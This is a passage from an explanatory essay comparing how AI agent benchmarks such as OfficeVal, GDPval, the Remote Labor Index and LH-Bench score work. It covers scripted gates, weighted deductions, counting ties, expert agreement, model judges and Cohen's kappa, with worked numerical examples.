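The judge's error rates on this test must also vary between agents. It disagreed with the human graders on about 17% of leaves. If it wrongly passed 17% of unmet requirements in every submission, even an agent that did nothing useful would score about 17%. But o3-mini scored 2.6% as an agent, so the judge must have wrongly passed a much smaller share of unmet requirements in weak submissions. A current agent's code would look much more convincing, and Li's comparison of model judges with test results suggests that this could make the judge too lenient. Starace and colleagues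 say they still wanted to test the judge on deliberately misleading submissions.

### OfficeVal's gate, points and deductions

OmegaUse-OfficeVal (OfficeVal) uses scripts for all its grading. The Chinese technology company Baidu released it in July 2026 with 100 tasks involving documents, spreadsheets and presentations. The tasks come from office workers' requests and took people an average of 2.3 hours. In *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind WebArena, grade each file from the recipient's point of view.

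The file must first pass every usability check, such as whether it has the right format, opens normally and remains editable. Each task has about two of these checks, and a file that fails any of them scores 0. Dong, Zhan and Hu use a similar gate before their graded score.

A file that passes is then scored on about 20 further items. Completing a requirement earns 1, 3 or 5 points, depending on how long and difficult the work would be for a person. Damage costs 1, 3 or 5 points, depending on how hard it would be to repair. Examples are a broken layout, changes to text that should have stayed the same, and editable text that the agent has turned into a picture. The formula is:

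**Score = U × (clipped points ÷ maximum points)**

U is 1 if the file passes every usability check and 0 if it doesn't. The clipped points are the points earned minus the deductions, with negative totals raised to 0. The maximum is the score for meeting every requirement without doing any damage.

Suppose a user asks an agent to reformat a report, and the four requirements are worth 5, 3, 3 and 1 points, or 12 in all. The agent earns 8 points for meeting the first two but loses 3 points for breaking a table. Its score is (8 − 3) ÷ 12, or 0.42. If it also turns an editable chart into a picture and loses another 5 points, it scores 0.

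Subtracting deductions from points makes sense in OfficeVal because both represent human effort. An agent that saves its user an hour but creates an hour of repairs hasn't helped. PaperBench's weights represent importance, so repair time couldn't be subtracted from them in the same way. But OfficeVal's scale is coarse, since the hardest item counts only five times as much as the easiest, even if it takes a person fifty times as long.

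A language model drafted the rubrics, experts revised them, and a coding agent turned them into grading scripts. Experts then graded files that agents had produced and compared their verdicts with the scripts' on each item. When the two disagreed, they corrected the code, clarified the item, agreed on a common standard or made the script accept another valid solution, depending on the cause. They repeated this until the scripts and the experts were "sufficiently aligned", but Zhou and colleagues don't say how often the two still disagreed.

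| | Average score | Tasks scoring 0 | Score weighted by hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human file for each task | 27.8 | 29% | 54.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 17.9 | – | 30.1 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 17.5 | 38% | 34.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17.0 | – | 31.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.5 | 50% | 27.1 |
| MiniMax M3 | 13.8 | 51% | 30.8 |

The last column multiplies each task's score by the hours people needed for it. All 100 tasks took about 232 hours, so Qwen3.7-Plus got credit for 15% of those hours and GLM-5.2 for 13%, although GLM-5.2 has the higher average score. The weights given to whole tasks can therefore change a ranking, as can the weights within a task. All five models come from Chinese developers, so 17.9 is a poor guide to what the strongest agents from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google would score.

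### One file under three rules

Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted items. An agent's spreadsheet meets eight of them, but the file won't open in a spreadsheet program. A script could still find the right numbers in it by reading the underlying data. The table compares this file with two others under three rules:

| File | Average of the items | Gate, then average | Everything required |
|---|---|---|---|
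| Meets eight items, won't open | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Meets eight items, opens | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Meets three items, opens | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

A plain average ranks the file that nobody can open above a working file with three correct items, and the gate reverses that order. A rule that requires every item to be correct, like strict completion on OSWorld 2.0, gives all three files the same score.

For someone who needs a finished spreadsheet, the gate gives the most sensible results of the three, but it doesn't account for how easily the user could fix the problem. A file with the wrong extension might take ten seconds to rename, while a corrupted one might be beyond repair, and both would score 0. A gate also makes grading errors more serious, because a script that wrongly fails a file at the gate removes all of its marks, compared with 5% for an error on one of 20 equal items.

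DuMateBench uses a fourth rule. Its 200 tasks come from real sessions on DuMate, Baidu's agent platform. Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DuMateBench*, combine the share of requirements that pass scripted checks with a model judge's assessment of quality:

**Score = 0.3 × requirement coverage + 0.7 × judged quality**

Of the 1,257 scripted checks, 93% test whether a file exists, has a valid format or contains the required content. A badly argued report could pass all of these, which is a good reason to give quality more weight. The judge scores each quality criterion from 0 to 4, and anything it can't assess counts as 0. If the scripts could still read the broken spreadsheet but the judge couldn't, the spreadsheet would score 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0, or 0.24.

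The weighting of the two parts can decide which agent ranks first. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the model, the agent program Claude Code scored slightly higher than its rival Hermes on judged quality (0.788 against 0.784), but Hermes met more of the requirements and so had the higher final score (0.818 against 0.814). Baidu's own agent, DuMate, ranked first with all four models, on tasks that its users had originally given it. Annotators reviewed the criteria, but Niu and colleagues describe no test of the judge's scores against human grading, so an independent check would be particularly useful.

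### Giving rare successes more weight

The rules so far use weights that someone chose for importance or effort. InfraBench, which tests agents on repairing computer infrastructure, calculates its weights from how often agents pass each check. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *InfraBench*, use this formula for a check that a share *p* of all recorded attempts passed:

**weight = (1 − p) + 0.1**

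InfraBench gives a check a weight of 0.1 if every attempt passes it and 1.1 if none does. Suppose a task has eight checks. Seven are easy, with a pass rate of 92% and a weight of 0.18 each, and no attempt has passed the eighth. An agent that passes only the seven easy checks would score 7 ÷ 8, or 0.875, with equal weights. With InfraBench's weights, it scores 1.26 ÷ (1.26 + 1.1), or about 0.53.

This spreads out the agents' scores, since easy checks no longer lift them all. It also prevents an agent that has done only the routine part of the job from getting a nearly full score. But a rarely passed check isn't necessarily an important one. In a task based on a real incident at a university computing centre, agents in strong attempts restored the service and passed 14 of 15 checks, but left a marker showing the incident as still open. Several of the best agents average 0.50 on this task. An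 operator would want the marker cleared, but probably wouldn't consider clearing it to be half the job.

Faulty checks do more damage under this method than they would under equal weights. If a check has a bug and rejects every correct solution, its pass rate is zero and it gets the highest possible weight. The weights also depend on which agents were in the first test. Gao and colleagues froze the weights so that adding new agents doesn't change old scores, and they recommend looking at the unweighted results as well.

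### How Agents' Last Exam turns expertise into scripts

*Agents' Last Exam* applies the same approach to a much wider range of work. It has 1,490 tasks across 55 fields, including manufacturing, music and radiology, and more than 250 industry experts helped to build it. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) asked the experts to submit projects they had already completed, often over days or weeks. Engineers turned each project into a task with a grading script. A committee of experts then checked the reference solution and whether the script was too strict or too lenient.

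Scripts do all the grading in 93.2% of the public task types, and the other 6.8% use a model judge. Most scripts apply a gate and then a graded score. In one manufacturing task, the agent plans the path of a cutting tool. If the tool would collide with something, the score is 0. Otherwise, the script compares the simulated part with the reference:

**Score = 0.70 × share of the surface within 0.3 mm + 0.30 × share within 2 mm**

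A part with 80% of its surface within 0.3 mm and 95% within 2 mm would score 0.56 + 0.285, or about 0.85. The tolerances and weights reflect a machinist's knowledge of which errors matter on this part, and the same formula is used to score every agent.

Other gates are harder to defend. In a music task, the agent must turn a recording of an orchestra into a printed score and a MIDI file, which stores the notes for a computer to play. It must also supply a screenshot of the score open in notation software. If any of the three is missing, the agent gets 0. Otherwise, pitch and rhythm count for 30% each, dynamics for 20%, and instruments and layout for 10% each. Claude Opus 4.7 exported a MIDI file but got 0 because the reviewers couldn't confirm that the other two files existed. A missing printed score is a real failure, but a musician would have no use for the screenshot, and an agent that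 produced a perfect score and MIDI file without it would also get 0.

Sun and colleagues avoid model judges where they can, because a new version of the judge could change the rankings and because a vague question about quality can't separate good work from nearly good work. Where they need a judge, they give it narrow yes-or-no questions. In a task about rebuilding a game, for instance, they ask whether an orange, sun-like circle appears in the corner of the window, which identifies the software the agent used. But some other questions are still rather vague, such as whether an object's "final material appearance" is "acceptable enough to pass".

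In the June 2026 results, the best system, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, got full marks on 24.0% of tasks. Zhang and colleagues' audit showed that some of the scripts behind such scores have faults despite the expert review. One script gave full marks to a solution that listed every transaction under "unknown customer", an error that an accountant reading the finished file would have caught.

### What experts can't settle in advance

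An expert writing a rubric has to predict both good solutions and mistakes, and the mistakes are harder to predict. Zhou and colleagues point out that they can list a task's requirements from its instructions, but can't list every way an agent might damage a file. An agent that damages a file in a way the rubric doesn't cover loses no points until someone adds a deduction, even though a person looking at the file might notice the damage at once.

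Separate items can also miss problems with the artifact as a whole. A report might have a correct summary of last year's sales and a well-written forecast, but base the forecast on different figures. If each item covers only one section, both sections can pass. The rubric's author could add an item for consistency, but would have to anticipate the problem.

The need for checkable items also affects which tasks a benchmark includes. Zhou and colleagues removed subjective requirements that they couldn't grade reliably. Agents' Last Exam rejects "Design an RPG game with monsters" because it has no objective target, but would accept a task to reproduce an existing game. Reproducing a game leaves out most of what a game designer does. High scores on such benchmarks are therefore weaker evidence that an agent can do jobs that depend on taste or on deciding what to make.

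Some benchmark designers try to catch bad criteria before using them. *LH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long business tasks, limits its experts' criteria to things a grader can verify in the trajectory or the artifact. For *APEX-Agents* (2026), which covers banking, consulting and law, experts who hadn't worked on a task did it from scratch. They did this for 96 tasks, a fifth of the benchmark, and found a minor problem with the instructions, rubric or other task data in 10% of them.

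Despite these losses, a fixed rubric applies the same criteria to every agent, and anyone with the files and scripts can repeat the grading cheaply.

OfficeVal's human scores suggest how much a fixed rubric's scores can differ from an expert's opinion of finished work. A senior expert had to approve each annotator's file before it counted, and annotators revised the files that weren't approved. Yet the scripts gave the best human file for each task an average of 27.8 out of 100, and gave it 0 on 29% of the tasks. The expert's check didn't cover every detail, so it may have missed real faults. But the developers had calibrated the scripts on files made by agents, so the scripts may not have recognised other valid ways of doing the work. Someone would have to compare the zero-scoring files with the scripts' verdicts to find out which explanation is right.

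## How GDPval has experts compare an agent's work with a professional's

GDPval, which OpenAI released in 2025, bases its main score on experts' judgments instead of a rubric. An expert compares a model's finished work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and decides which is better. The expert can consider anything in the files, including mistakes that a rubric would miss because its author didn't anticipate them. However, experts may disagree about which file is better.

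### Tasks from 44 occupations

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. The researchers chose occupations with high total wages in which people work mostly on a computer, such as lawyers, film editors and property managers. The benchmark has at least 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all. OpenAI published five tasks per occupation, and the scores come from these 220.

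The professionals who wrote the tasks had an average of 14 years' experience and based them on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and the professional's own *deliverable*, or finished work. In one example from Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026), a review for Epoch AI, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote. The model gets the customer's request and a spreadsheet of prices, looks up the relevant World Health Organization standards online, and delivers an Excel file. Other tasks call for slides, video or engineering drawings. The published tasks take a professional nearly seven hours on average.

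Grading works like this:

1. The model produces its deliverable from the request and the reference files.
2. Another expert in the same occupation receives the request, the reference files and the unlabelled deliverables.
3. The expert ranks them, with ties allowed, and explains the decision in writing.

At launch, each model attempted every task three times and three experts graded each attempt, which gave nine verdicts per task and 1,980 per model.

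The comparison isn't perfectly blind, because OpenAI removed the models' names from the filenames but didn't edit the files' contents. Claude often wrote in the first person, OpenAI's models tended to use em dashes, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. An expert with strong feelings about AI could have let these clues influence their judgment.

### What counting ties does to the score

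The headline figure is the share of verdicts in which the model's work won or tied. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest share at launch, 47.6%. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* presented this as the share of times the AI did *better* than the expert, but the figure includes ties. The mistake is easy to make because OpenAI's own cost analysis defines "win rate" as wins only, yet its figure for GPT-5, 39.0%, is almost the same as the 38.8% on the chart that TechRadar describes.

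By February 2026, the best score was 74%. Brand and Burnham list wins and ties separately for two versions of GPT-5.2, so the effect of each way of counting is easy to calculate:

| | GPT-5.2 Pro | GPT-5.2 (extra-high reasoning) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Ties | 14% | 21% | – |
| Losses | 26% | 29% | – |
| Wins plus ties | 74% | 71% | 3 points |
| Wins plus half the ties | 67% | 60.5% | 6.5 points |

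Counting ties in full also changes what a score of 50% means. Suppose experts compare the work of two equally good professionals and call 20% of the comparisons a tie. Each professional wins 40%, so each scores 60%. A model that scores 50% against a professional would therefore be the weaker of the two. If a tie counts as half a win instead, equally good work scores 50% however many ties there are.

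By that standard, Claude Opus 4.1 was further behind than it appears from the 47.6% figure, because the experts preferred the professionals' work in 52.4% of verdicts. GPT-5.2 Pro was ahead however the verdicts are counted, with more than twice as many wins as losses.

Brand and Burnham prefer to report wins and ties together because some tasks leave little room to improve on the professional's work. For example, a model that answers a simple customer enquiry perfectly may get only a tie.

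### How often experts agree

Agreement between two experts who graded the same deliverable was about 71%, and agreement between the experts and OpenAI's automated grader, a version of GPT-5, was about 66%. Patwardhan and colleagues score a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and define agreement as 1 minus the difference between two graders' scores. A win and a loss therefore count as no agreement and a win and a tie count as half, so the percentages aren't the share of identical verdicts.

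The automated grader's 66% agreement with experts is five points below the experts' agreement with one another, and perhaps only six points above what a grader could get without opening the files. If experts call a fifth of comparisons a tie, a grader that called every comparison a tie would score full agreement on that fifth and half agreement on the rest, for an average of 60%.

Agreement is highest for weak models, whose work is easy for experts to tell apart from a professional's. The automated grader also agreed with experts less often on the work of OpenAI's stronger models, which fits earlier evidence that models favour their own output. OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 tasks from automated grading, partly because the grader can't use the internet or run programming languages other than Python.

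The experts' disagreement limits how finely GDPval can rank models. Leave ties aside, and suppose that each task has a majority opinion, which any one expert shares with probability *q*. Two experts agree if both share it or both depart from it:

**q² + (1 − q)² = 0.71, so q ≈ 0.82**

On this simple model, about 18% of verdicts go against the majority. If most experts would prefer an AI model's work on 60% of tasks, its expected score is 0.6 × 0.82 + 0.4 × 0.18, or about 56%. If they would prefer its work on 70% of tasks, the expected score is about 63%. A real gap of 10 points therefore shrinks to about 6.5, for the same reason that other grading errors shrink the gaps between agents. Averaging more verdicts gives a more precise estimate of the smaller gap but doesn't restore the full 10 points. Taking a majority vote on each task would restore part of the difference.

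The choice of tasks also adds uncertainty. With 220 tasks, a score around 70% has a standard error of up to about three points, so the three-point gap between the two versions of GPT-5.2 is weak evidence that one is better.

Some of the disagreement among graders probably comes from different priorities rather than mistakes. Two lawyers may prefer different drafts of a contract because one values brevity and the other wants every contingency covered, and adding more graders would not settle which draft is better.

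### Formatting, length and full instructions

The appearance of the work affects the experts' verdicts. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, and more than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a new prompt that told the model to turn each page into an image, inspect it and fix any faults, but gave it no new information about the 44 occupations. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the model's win rate rose by five percentage points.

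The prompt also told GPT-5 not to be too wordy, so shorter text may account for some of the improvement. An expert could see a long report as thorough or padded, and this experiment doesn't separate the effect of length from that of layout.

Experts can reasonably reward good formatting, since no client wants a PDF full of black squares, but their judgment is biased when a polished layout distracts them from a wrong number. When GDPval launched, Claude Opus 4.1 came first. It excelled in appearance, while GPT-5 excelled in accuracy, such as following instructions and getting calculations right. Each expert decides how to weigh a slide deck's appearance against small errors, whereas a rubric's weights are written down for anyone to read, though they may be just as debatable.

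GDPval's tasks also give the model more help than an employee usually gets, because the request contains the necessary context. The model has one attempt and cannot ask questions. In a separate test, the researchers cut the requests to an average of 42% of their original length by leaving out details such as where to find data in the reference files and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, partly because it struggled to work out the missing context. High scores on the normal tasks are therefore better evidence that a model can carry out a well-defined assignment than that it can work out what the assignment should be.

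As in METR's reviews of code, the single attempt may understate what a model can do.

Some tasks have also become easier with time. Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5% of the tasks are set at a date that has passed. One is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a newer model can look up what happened.

### Would a client accept it?

The Remote Labor Index (RLI), which Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released in October 2025, uses a question closer to the one a paying customer would ask. It contains 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on the website Upwork, in fields including architecture, product design, animation, audio and data analysis (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). The average project took a freelancer 28.9 hours and cost $633, though the medians were 11.5 hours and $200.

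The agent gets the brief and the client's input files. An evaluator then opens its work next to the freelancer's in a web-based viewer and chooses one of three grades:

1. The agent's work doesn't satisfy the brief as well as the freelancer's, or is of much lower quality, so a reasonable client wouldn't accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's work, and a reasonable client would accept it.
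3. It meets the standard for grade 2 and is also better overall than the freelancer's work.

Three evaluators grade each project, and the majority decides. The *automation rate* is the share of projects graded 2 or 3. Unlike GDPval's experts, the evaluators know which work is the human reference, which could lead them to grade the alternative more harshly.

Mazeika and colleagues had considered writing a rubric for each project, but in early tests a deliverable could meet the individual rubric items and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design.

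The best automation rate has risen quickly:

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.25% | 51 |

The October 2026 figure comes from Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, which lists GPT-6 Astra at 20.83%, just one project behind.

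Better set-ups account for some of the rise. The first agents had an hour per project, according to Brand and Burnham, and a budget of $30, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. For the July results, agents had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50 to $150, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. A second agent criticised the work until it approved the work or the money ran out. But the models have clearly improved too, even allowing for Fable 5's larger budget, because Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Claude Opus 4.8 (8.3%) in this newer set-up.

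The evaluators' 94.4% agreement rate is far higher than GDPval's 71%, but it is little evidence that they would agree about good work, because nearly every project failed when it was measured. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the agents' work became more complex.

### Preference and acceptability

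GPT-5 won or tied about 39% of GDPval's comparisons but completed only 1.7% of RLI's projects. One possible explanation is that graders answer different questions in the two benchmarks. If an agent and a professional both deliver a poor floor plan, a grader choosing between them may still prefer the agent's, while a client would reject both. Conversely, if both plans are excellent, the agent's may lose the comparison even though any client would pay for it.

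The second case seems to have been common on GDPval. OpenAI had other experts re-examine a sample of the deliverables with which GPT-5 had lost. They rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic, including about 3% as catastrophic. In another 23% of ratings, they considered the model's work better than the professional's. They judged the remaining half or so acceptable but weaker than the professional's.

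That means about 71% of the losing work was usable. If all the work that won or tied was usable too, GPT-5's acceptability rate on GDPval would have been roughly 39% + 0.71 × 61%, or 82%. This is a rough upper estimate, because some of the winning work may have been unusable. Still, asking only whether the work was acceptable would probably have raised GPT-5's score, so changing the question can't by itself explain a drop to 1.7%.

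RLI's standard is stricter than acceptability, because the agent's work must satisfy the brief as well as the freelancer's work does. A logo that is good enough to use but slightly worse than the freelancer's doesn't quite fit grade 1 or grade 2, but the evaluator has to choose one.

Most of the gap probably comes from differences in the tasks. GDPval mainly involves research and writing tasks that produce text or office files, while RLI focuses more on images, video and 3D models. The first agents tested on RLI often failed in obvious ways. One common failure was a video far shorter than requested, such as eight seconds instead of eight minutes, and 17.6% of deliverables had corrupted files or similar technical faults. The time limit may also have hurt the agents' results.

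The Center for AI Safety found that newer agents succeed about as often on RLI projects that took freelancers a long time as on short ones, so project length isn't the explanation, at least within RLI. An agent may fail to transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, yet finish hours' worth of coding in minutes. On GDPval, by contrast, win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer.

It isn't obvious how high humans could score on either measure. METR's maintainers rejected some code that had already been merged, and a second freelancer's version of an RLI project might also fail. Grading a few such versions under the same rule would give a fairer figure to compare with the agents' 21%.

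### What an expert hour buys

Expert grading is slow and expensive. Each comparison on GDPval took over an hour, so the 1,980 verdicts on one model took about 2,000 hours. OpenAI values the average first review, which takes 109 minutes, at $86, or about $47 an hour. At that rate, grading one model would cost roughly $94,000. The real cost is probably higher, because the rate is based on median wages and the experts were unusually experienced.

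RLI takes much less time to grade. Its evaluators spend 11.4 minutes on average, with a limit of 20, so three evaluations of all 240 projects add up to about 137 hours. Eleven minutes is very little time to check work that took a freelancer 29 hours. It's enough to reject a truncated video, but confirming that every dimension in a building plan is correct could take much longer. As agents make fewer obvious mistakes, evaluators will either need more time or miss more of the subtle ones. Mazeika and colleagues audited every deliverable their evaluators had accepted, which was easy when the best agent had six, but the best agent now has 51.

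An expert's hour also yields a written reason, and OpenAI used these reasons to work out that GPT-5 was losing on formatting. The time spent is informative as well, because anyone who uses a model at work has to check the result. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate how long a task takes if a professional tries the model once, reviews its work and starts again from scratch if it isn't good enough:

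**Expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × professional's time**

For GPT-5, that is about 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes, compared with 404 without the model. The model works about 90 times as fast as the professional, but using it saves only 11% of the professional's time. A model with a win rate below about 28% would make the task take longer, because reviewing its work would take more time than it saved.

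This estimate is pessimistic in that a professional could repair a usable draft instead of starting again, but optimistic in that it leaves out the cost of a catastrophic mistake that the reviewer misses.

### When models replace the experts

A model judge removes most of this expense, and testers can run it on every new model. The Center for AI Safety built one for RLI, an agent that opens both deliverables in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The developers adjusted its threshold until its acceptance rate on four earlier models matched the human rate of 3.3%. They then tried it on two newer models:

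| Model | Human evaluators | Model judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But anyone who relied on its absolute figures would have concluded, months too early, that agents could do almost a fifth of the projects.

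One bathroom design shows how such a judge can go wrong. The client had asked for photorealistic images of the redesigned room. GPT-5.5 made a convincing one with an image generator, but the 3D model it delivered was crude and untextured. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D project and inspect the geometry, and current agents are weak at operating that kind of software. The critic in the newer set-up may have added to the problem, because it had the agents revise their work until another model accepted it, and work that one model accepts may be more likely to be accepted by a second.

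Artificial Analysis also replaces GDPval's experts with models, but in its version, GDPval-AA, they compare a model's work with that of other models instead of a professional's. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each model attempts the 220 public tasks once, and a panel of models judges the work. The results become *Elo ratings*, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player will beat the other. Artificial Analysis sets the scale by fixing DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's rating at 1600.

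Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1* ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first with a score of 1866, ahead of Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. These three are practically level, since a nine-point lead on a standard Elo scale means winning about 51% of comparisons.

None of these ratings can be converted into OpenAI's percentage of wins and ties, because the professionals' work isn't part of the comparison. A rating of 1866 means the judges usually prefer Opus 5.5's work to DeepSeek's, but both could be better or worse than a professional's. RLI also has an Elo rating, but its human evaluators judge which agent came closer to completing the project, and it fixes the freelancers' rating at 1,000. Manus, the best agent at launch, had 509. Adding the professionals' files to GDPval-AA would supply the same reference point, but a judge as lenient as the one in the RLI test could overstate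 how close the models come to the professionals.

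## How LH-Bench scores process and product separately

LH-Bench scores an agent's method and its finished work separately, then compares both scores with an expert's preferences. GDPval's experts and the Remote Labor Index's evaluators look only at finished work, so their grades don't show whether the agent used a sound method. Chandwani and Gupta introduced LH-Bench in *Beyond Binary Correctness* (March 2026). The benchmark has 33 tasks in which an agent turns a website's design into working code, and 183 chapters from 41 courses, for which the agent makes videos, animations or slides from source documents. The paper reports separate process and product scores only for the design tasks.

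For these tasks, experts write a step-by-step workflow guide for the agent and a rubric for the judges. The two overlap heavily, and the agent earns points for steps the guide requires: inspecting the design before coding, taking colours and fonts from the design file instead of guessing them, and previewing its pages as it works.

### One design, from file to score

The designs come from Figma, a program for designing websites and apps. One example has five screens, including a product page and a page that lists a category of products, as in an online shop. A run on this design goes through these stages:

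1. The agent reads the design's structure through Figma's programming interface and exports the images it needs.
2. It writes the code and opens a preview. In some set-ups, automatic checks then report problems such as a blank page, so that the agent can fix them.
3. It publishes the finished site.
4. A browser opens each page and takes a screenshot. A vision model, Gemini 3, compares the screenshots with images of the original screens and scores the product.
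5. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 each read the trajectory and score the process. The process score is their average.
6. An expert sees the site next to another agent's version, without knowing which agent made which, and picks the better one.

The product score is a weighted average of eight criteria, each scored from 1 to 5. The two with the most weight are whether the site contains all the design's components (20%) and whether the layout is right (18%). The others include colours, typography and how the page responds when a user hovers over a button.

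The process score has four criteria on the same scale:

- *Design inspection* (30%): a 3 means that the agent exported every image in the right format. For a 4, it must also organise the files sensibly and study the design's structure before coding.
- *Design tokens* (25%): tokens are shared definitions of colours, fonts, spacing and other styles. A 3 requires a file that covers at least four of six kinds of style. For a 4, the agent must also create that file before it writes any components, and leave no styles typed directly into the code.
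- *Component architecture* (25%): this covers how well the agent divides the pages into reusable parts.
- *Build verification* (20%): a 3 means that the code builds. For a 4, the agent must also open a preview and fix at least one thing it saw there.

Suppose an agent scores 4, 2, 4 and 3 on these criteria, for a process score of 3.3. If the pages look almost identical to the design, its product score might be 4.5. A developer would learn that the site looks right but its colours are scattered through the code. With a single pass/fail verdict, the developer would miss this, and the benchmark's designers would have to decide how many misplaced pixels should fail a page.

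The expert also rates the winner of each comparison from 1 to 5. A 5 means the site is ready for production. A 4 means its system of styles is well defined, but the images and fine spacing need another engineering sprint (a fixed period of teamwork, often two weeks). Chandwani and Gupta count a 4 or 5 as a pass, which turns the rating into a lenient pass/fail check. Of the winning sites, 60% passed, including some that still needed another sprint.

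### What the two scores showed

Chandwani and Gupta tested three agent programs, each with a model from the company that makes it:

| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.2) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Product score** | 4.19 ± 0.28 | 3.94 ± 0.36 | 3.73 ± 0.44 |
| **Process score** | 3.27 ± 0.14 | 3.16 ± 0.15 | 2.80 ± 0.11 |
| Design inspection | 3.40 | 3.52 | 2.95 |
| Design tokens | 2.88 | 2.64 | 1.66 |
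| Component architecture | 3.58 | 3.34 | 3.28 |
| Build verification | 3.21 | 2.97 | 3.45 |

Gemini CLI had the lowest process score, even though it did best on build verification. It was weak on design tokens, which account for about 0.25 of the 0.36-point gap between it and Codex. A developer who knows this could try to fix it with a better prompt.

It also shows that "process" is a loose label. A token file is part of the code the agent leaves behind, so it belongs to the product as much as to the process. The vision model can't detect it from a screenshot, but a programmer who later changes the site's colours would notice if it were missing. The process score therefore includes some of the code quality that METR's maintainers cared about.

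Codex's low score on build verification may reflect the set-up as much as the agent. Codex opened a preview in only 5 of 34 runs, while Claude Code did so in 30 of 32 and Gemini CLI in all 30. However, the automatic checks on previews worked in Claude Code and Gemini CLI, but Codex had no way to run them. Claude Code may also have had an advantage because, according to Chandwani and Gupta, Claude models are trained to recognise the format of the workflow guide.

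A language model found 590 errors in the trajectories of the 96 design runs, and the agents recovered from 415 of them (70%). They fixed all 11 build errors and 30 of 33 syntax errors, which produce precise messages, but only one of six configuration errors. Chandwani and Gupta conclude that recovery depends on the quality of the error message. That is plausible, but some kinds of error may be harder to fix whatever the message, and six configuration errors are very few.

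### Cohen's kappa

The process score depends on three models' opinions, so it matters whether they agree. As with the Remote Labor Index's evaluators, a high share of identical verdicts could be largely due to chance. Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960, now called *Cohen's kappa* (κ). Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Eval*, a benchmark built from people's real requests to coding agents, write it as:

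**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

Suppose two judges grade 100 runs and each passes 80 of them:

| | Judge B passes | Judge B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A passes | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Judge A fails | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 84 of the 100 runs. If each had passed 80% of runs at random, they would both have passed a run 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both failed it 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so chance agreement is 68%. Kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

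The correction for chance agreement can be large. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), the majority vote of three model judges matched the experts' majority on 69.2% of comparisons, but kappa was only 0.30.

LH-Bench scores run from 1 to 5, and it uses a version of kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of its size. A 3 against a 4 counts as 1, and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16. Kappa is then 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. Kappa for the three process judges averaged 0.60 and ranged from 0.34 for component architecture to 0.67 for build verification.

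The four criteria average 0.52, below the headline figure of 0.60, probably because the headline figure pools all the ratings, so judges also get credit for agreeing that agents generally do worse on tokens than on components. That agreement is real, but it doesn't help distinguish one run from another.

### Expert-written and model-written criteria

One of the paper's main claims is that criteria written by experts are more reliable than criteria written by a model. Chandwani and Gupta had the same three judges score the same 92 runs with both:

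| Pair of judges | Eight model-written criteria | Four expert-written criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Claude and GPT | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Average | 0.46 | 0.60 |

Average agreement rose considerably when experts wrote the rubric instead of a model, but the rubric also changed in two other ways. The experts wrote half as many criteria, and they tied each score to something a judge could find in the trajectory, while the model used general labels from "Inadequate" to "Expert". Either change could have raised agreement no matter who wrote the criteria. Chandwani and Gupta attribute much of the improvement to the second. In their example, judges can easily check whether an agent created a token file before writing components, but have to interpret a question about "good planning". A model could be told to write four criteria that are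 as easy to check. Until someone tries that, it is unclear whether experts are needed to write the better rubric.

Claude and GPT agreed with each other about equally well under both rubrics, so almost all of the improvement comes from pairs that include Gemini. With a different third judge, the improvement might have been much smaller.

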